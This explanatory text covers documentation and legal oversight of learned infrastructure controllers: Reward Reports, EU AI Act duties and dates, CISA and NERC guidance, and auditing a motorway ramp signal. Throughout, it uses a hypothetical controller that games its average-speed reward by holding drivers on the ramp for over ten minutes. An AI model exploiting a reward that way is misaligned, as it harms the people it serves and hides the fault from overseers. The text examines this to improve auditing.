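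A distilled tree can also misrepresent the network. The usual measure of agreement is fidelity, the share of cases in which the tree and the network choose the same action. Suppose a scheduler makes 10,000 decisions, 100 of them when memory is nearly full. A tree that matches the network on every decision except those 100 still has a fidelity of 99%. VIPER's weights make this less likely, but they don't help with situations that never came up in the simulator. An operator can avoid the mismatch by running the tree instead of the network, so that the scheduler follows the rule people have read, though it may perform worse.

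Even a rule that everyone understands can serve the wrong goal. In Mao and colleagues' continuous test, the rule "Give every free executor to the smallest job" used the executors so inefficiently that the backlog kept growing. The tuned rule that came closest to Decima is also simple to state. It gives each job a share of the executors proportional to $T^{\alpha}$, where $T$ is the job's total work. The best value of $\alpha$ was usually about −1, which gives a job with ten times the work a tenth as many executors. The researchers chose $\alpha$ to lower the average completion time, but anyone who can read the formula can ask whether the teams with large jobs would agree to it.

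## Documentation and legal duties for operators

People can question a reward function only if somebody has written down what it rewards and what it leaves out. Researchers have proposed a standard document for this purpose, and the European Union's AI Act will require similar records for some controllers.

Suppose a European road authority buys a learned controller for the traffic light on a motorway ramp. The supplier trained it to maximise average speed, and like the merge policy, it does this by leaving cars on the ramp. In its first month the average speed rises from 72 to 81 km/h, but at busy times some drivers wait on the ramp for more than ten minutes, and a few write to complain. The speed logs show only the improvement, so an auditor would need another record to find the fault.

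### What a Reward Report records

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a six-part document that the people responsible for a learned system start before deployment and keep updating afterwards.

| Part | What it records | For the ramp controller |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The authority, the supplier and an address for drivers |
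| Optimisation intent | The goal, why learning suits it better than written rules, what the reward measures, and what else the operator watches | Average speed is in the reward, and the time spent on the ramp is not |
| Institutional interface | Who has an interest in the system and how they can contest its decisions | Ramp users, and residents of nearby streets |
| Implementation | How the designers built the reward, what the sensors measure and how often the system retrains | Whether the average includes stationary cars |
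| Evaluation | Tests before deployment, how far they apply to the real system, and any surprises | How controllers trained on other rewards behaved |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events force an earlier update, and a log of changes | A review whenever a driver waits more than five minutes |

Two of the template's questions apply directly to the ramp. The first is which measures matter for oversight but are missing from the reward, and why. An honest supplier might answer that it considered waiting time and dropped it because the ramp has no sensor. For the second, designers compare the behaviour that different specifications produce, where applicable. If the supplier had also trained controllers on travel time, the comparison would probably show those controllers letting cars onto the motorway.

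In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a policy paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) explain why documentation should start before deployment. They argue that the main risks of reinforcement learning come from how designers set up the task, whereas those of most other machine learning lie in the outputs, such as unfair decisions. The setup matters because designers have to define good traffic flow, for example, before a car can learn to drive well in it. The paper sorts these design choices into four groups: how far ahead the system looks, what it is rewarded for, which information it ignores, and how several learners train together.

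The record also has to continue after deployment, because some important facts appear only then. Older documentation, such as model cards and datasheets, describes a trained model or a dataset at one moment. Gilbert and Lambert's group regard the change log as the main difference between their format and these older ones. Each entry gives the date of a change, what prompted it and what the team learned, so a later reader can compare what the designers expected with what happened.

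### Feedback outside the measured system

The template also covers which effects of its actions the controller will receive as data and which it will not. Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback.

- **Control feedback** runs from what the controller observes to what it does. The ramp light reacts to the speeds on the motorway, while the policy itself stays the same.
- **Behaviour feedback** runs from the collected data to the policy. The supplier retrains the controller on last month's traffic.
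- **Exogenous feedback** happens when the surroundings change in response to the controller. Drivers learn to avoid the ramp.

Exogenous feedback can make a bad controller look better. Suppose 1,000 drivers a day used the ramp and 300 now cut through a residential street instead. The ramp queue shortens, complaints fall, and the next training run uses data that show less demand on the ramp.

Similarly, navigation apps sent drivers through Los Gatos, California, to avoid congestion. The town's director of parks and public works said the apps could not respond fast enough to the overload they had created.

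A designer could in principle bring such effects inside the system by adding sensors and lengthening the planning horizon. Gilbert and colleagues doubt this is possible in practice and consider some exogenous feedback unavoidable. The problem overlaps with scope misspecification, but even careful study of past data would not fully reveal it, because drivers start avoiding the ramp only after the controller goes live.

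### The freeway example

The paper includes a Reward Report for an imagined deployment on California's State Route 24. A central controller advises automated cars near a freeway exit on lanes and acceleration, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. The reward is

$$r(t) = \lVert v_{\text{des}}\rVert - \lVert v_{\text{des}} - v(t)\rVert - \alpha \sum_i \max\left(h_{\max} - h_i(t),\, 0\right),$$

where $v_{\text{des}}$ is the desired speed of 25 metres per second, $v(t)$ is the actual speed and $h_i$ is the time gap in seconds between automated car $i$ and the vehicle ahead. With $h_{\max} = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, each automated car can lose at most 0.1 for following too closely.

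The accompanying text describes $v(t)$ as a single speed for the whole system, but double bars usually denote the length of a vector, which here would have one entry per car. The difference matters in the earlier ten-car example, where either all ten cars travel at 20 metres per second or one stops and the other nine travel at 25.

| Reading of $v(t)$ | Reward if the car merges | Reward if the car stops |
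|---|---|---|
| The average speed of all cars | $25 - 5 = 20$ | $25 - 2.5 = 22.5$ |
| One speed for each car | $79.1 - 15.8 = 63.2$ | $79.1 - 25 = 54.1$ |

Stranding a car raises the reward under the first reading and lowers it under the second. The gap penalty is too small to change either result. Under the second reading, stopping one car would still raise the reward if there were more than 25 cars on the road and all the others still reached 25 metres per second. Because the two readings can give opposite results, an auditor would have to check the code as well as the description.

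The imagined operator also watches measures outside the reward, including throughput and the average and longest times vehicles spend in a region. The longest time would quickly reveal a stranded car, as long as the region includes the ramp.

According to the change log, the team first simulated a 500-metre stretch of road, which was too short for the waves to form. The team noticed because the controller earned less reward on the road than in simulation, and it extended the simulated stretch to 800 metres after consulting Caltrans, the state transport department. Comparing rewards in this way would not reveal the problem with our road authority's controller, which earns all the reward its supplier predicted. Log entries about stakeholder complaints and new oversight measures might reveal it.

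There is little evidence of adoption. Besides the freeway example, the paper includes reports on a chatbot, a film recommendation site and a game-playing program, and the researchers invite others to contribute more to a public collection. The report on the film site records real changes from 1997 to 2015, but the researchers compiled it from published material. None of the four reports comes from an operator of live infrastructure who kept it up to date.

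### Which controllers the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law, and EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, lists it as in force. Its most demanding rules apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of Annex III, these include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

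Much therefore depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction can endanger them. The provider, usually the supplier, determines the intended purpose. According to Recital 7, part of the regulation's explanatory introduction, a system has no safety function if its only purpose is performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

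Recital 55 of the original Act supports the same conclusion. It describes the safety components of critical infrastructure as systems, such as water pressure monitors, that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not necessary for it to function. A controller that runs the infrastructure from minute to minute doesn't fit that description well.

The table gives a likely reading for controllers like those in the earlier cases, if a European operator used them. Courts could decide otherwise.

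| Controller | Main purpose | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned traffic signal behind a conventional safety controller | Shorter waits | Probably not |
| Cooling controller in a data centre | Lower energy use | Probably not |
| Congestion controller or cluster scheduler | Faster or fuller use of capacity | Probably not |
| Grid assistant that recommends ways to prevent overloads | Avoiding damage and blackouts | Possibly |
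| Variable speed limits meant to reduce crashes | Safety | Probably |

This test gives suppliers a reason to describe their products carefully. A product advertised as reducing crashes is more likely to fall under the high-risk rules than one advertised as shortening journeys, even if both contain the same neural network.

The ramp controller's purpose is efficiency, so it could qualify only because of the danger its failure would cause. A queue that backs up from the ramp onto a fast road could cause a crash. The supplier might reply that a controller holding drivers at a permanent red light hasn't failed, because it is doing exactly what its training rewarded. Those drivers would find the reply unconvincing, but the definition doesn't settle whether a badly chosen objective counts as a malfunction.

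The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) may help with borderline cases. On its page about the draft, the Commission promises practical examples of systems that should and should not count as high-risk. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft also dates from May, two months before the EU adopted the amended definition.

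Under the EU AI Act, a provider that concludes its controller isn't a safety component may not have to document why. Article 6(3) exempts some systems listed in Annex III if they pose no significant risk, and providers that rely on this exemption must document their assessment, but a provider that has already ruled out the safety component category doesn't need the exemption.

### The duties and when they start

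The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system or puts its name on it, and the deployer, who uses it. The road authority is the deployer, and would also be the provider if it had commissioned the controller and put it into service under its own name.

| Provision | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Provider | Identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and test the system against measures chosen in advance |
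| Article 11 and Annex IV | Provider | Document the system, including what it optimises for and the reasons for the main design choices |
| Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Both | The provider builds in automatic logging, and each party keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| Article 15 | Provider | Achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
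| Article 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and report risks |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |

Annex IV comes closest to a Reward Report. A supplier of a high-risk ramp controller would have to state that the controller optimises average speed and explain why. The annex has no separate entry for measures that the designers rejected, although a full explanation of the choice would probably mention them. The supplier keeps this file for the authorities, so the public wouldn't see it.

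Article 15 also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs distort the system's future inputs. This feedback rule might cover a controller that retrains on traffic data after driving some of the traffic away, but it doesn't require anyone to count cars on the residential street.

Several of the Act's protections for affected people leave out critical infrastructure. Article 27 requires many public bodies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but exempts infrastructure systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, with the same exemption. Drivers who suspect a breach of the Act can still complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. The supplier would have to report a serious incident, but for infrastructure that means a serious and irreversible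 disruption, so a ramp queue, which clears once the light turns green, would not qualify.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Because standards and national authorities were not ready, the European Union postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that the new date is in Article 113 of the amended Act. The Commission must also publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

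Controllers already in use have more time to comply. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without new duties, as long as the design stays the same. For a controller that retrains every night, it is unclear whether a new policy from the same training program counts as a design change. Road authorities can rely on this exemption only temporarily, because the original Act gave older systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply.

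### Guidance from CISA and NERC

The American cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, including those of Germany and the Netherlands, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which gives advice on using AI securely in the computers and devices that run physical processes. The document creates no legal duties, and NSA (2025), one of the co-authors, calls it an information sheet.

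CISA warns of models that drift over time and systems that bypass safety processes, among other risks. At a motorway ramp, roadworks might change the traffic until the controller's training no longer fits it, or the controller might override a rule that clears the ramp when the queue gets too long. But a controller that strands drivers because its reward favours doing so has neither fault. It may predict motorway speeds perfectly and obey every safety rule, so an engineer who checked only for drift and bypasses would approve it.

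The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It has also published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, which the American Public Power Association, a trade body, has summarised. NERC notes in the paper that the grid is growing more complex and that there is a surge of new products. The white paper is not a reliability standard, so a utility would break no rule by ignoring it. A control room that uses a learned assistant must still meet the mandatory standards, regardless of who or what suggested an action. Neither the standards nor the white paper applies to roads.

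### Auditing the ramp

An auditor visiting the road authority in 2028 could ask for five kinds of evidence. The table covers the case where the Act's duties apply to the controller, which is more favourable to the auditor.

| Evidence | Would a Reward Report include it? | Would the AI Act require it? | Would it reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average speeds | Yes | Probably, in the logs or monitoring data | No, they show an improvement |
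| The statement that the controller maximises average speed | Yes | Yes, under Annex IV | Only to a reader who thinks of the ramp |
| The reason for leaving out waiting time | Yes, if the operator watches waiting time | Partly, as a reason for a design choice | Probably |
| Complaints from ramp users | Yes, if they lead to a review | Not by name | Yes |
| The longest wait on the ramp | Only if the operator chooses to watch it | Only if the provider identifies it as a risk | Yes |

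A Reward Report covers the useful evidence most directly, but nobody is required to write one. The Act can require a supplier to produce records, but its risk management covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and a ten-minute wait may not count as such a risk. If the controller falls outside the definition of a safety component, the auditor has no right under these provisions to anything in the table. The road authority may still have letters of complaint, even if no law requires it to keep them.

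### Objectives in the open, or paperwork

Supporters of these duties argue that writing an objective down lets other people dispute it. In the Berkeley paper, Gilbert and colleagues want design choices that third parties can audit, people can challenge in court and those affected can endorse. They compare the future designer of such systems to a civil engineer, who needs certification from public authorities before building a bridge. The ramp example supports their case, because a councillor who knows nothing about neural networks can read "maximises average speed" and ask what happens to the cars waiting on the ramp.

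The opposite worry is that suppliers will fill in forms without finding out how their controllers behave. The imagined freeway report shows how easily errors go unnoticed in documentation. It counts 1,800 steps of 0.2 seconds in a simulated hour, when there would be 18,000. Its main text describes traffic leaving the freeway, but a caption describes vehicles entering it. These errors are harmless in an illustration, but experts wrote the report as a model for others. Gilbert and colleagues also didn't test whether teams that keep such a report catch more faults than teams that don't.

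Article 9 requires tests, and the Reward Report devotes a part to them. The weakness is that a supplier could choose average speed as its measure, pass easily and document the result in full. For infrastructure systems, Article 43 also lets the provider assess its own compliance without an outside body. Gilbert and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for leaving specific design decisions open to interpretation and often treating the system as fixed.

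The road authority can close much of this gap through its purchase contract, without waiting for December 2027. It could set a maximum wait on the ramp and have someone other than the supplier test the controller in a simulator, with heavy motorway traffic and a single car at the light. After the first month, it could compare the test result with footage from a camera on the ramp.
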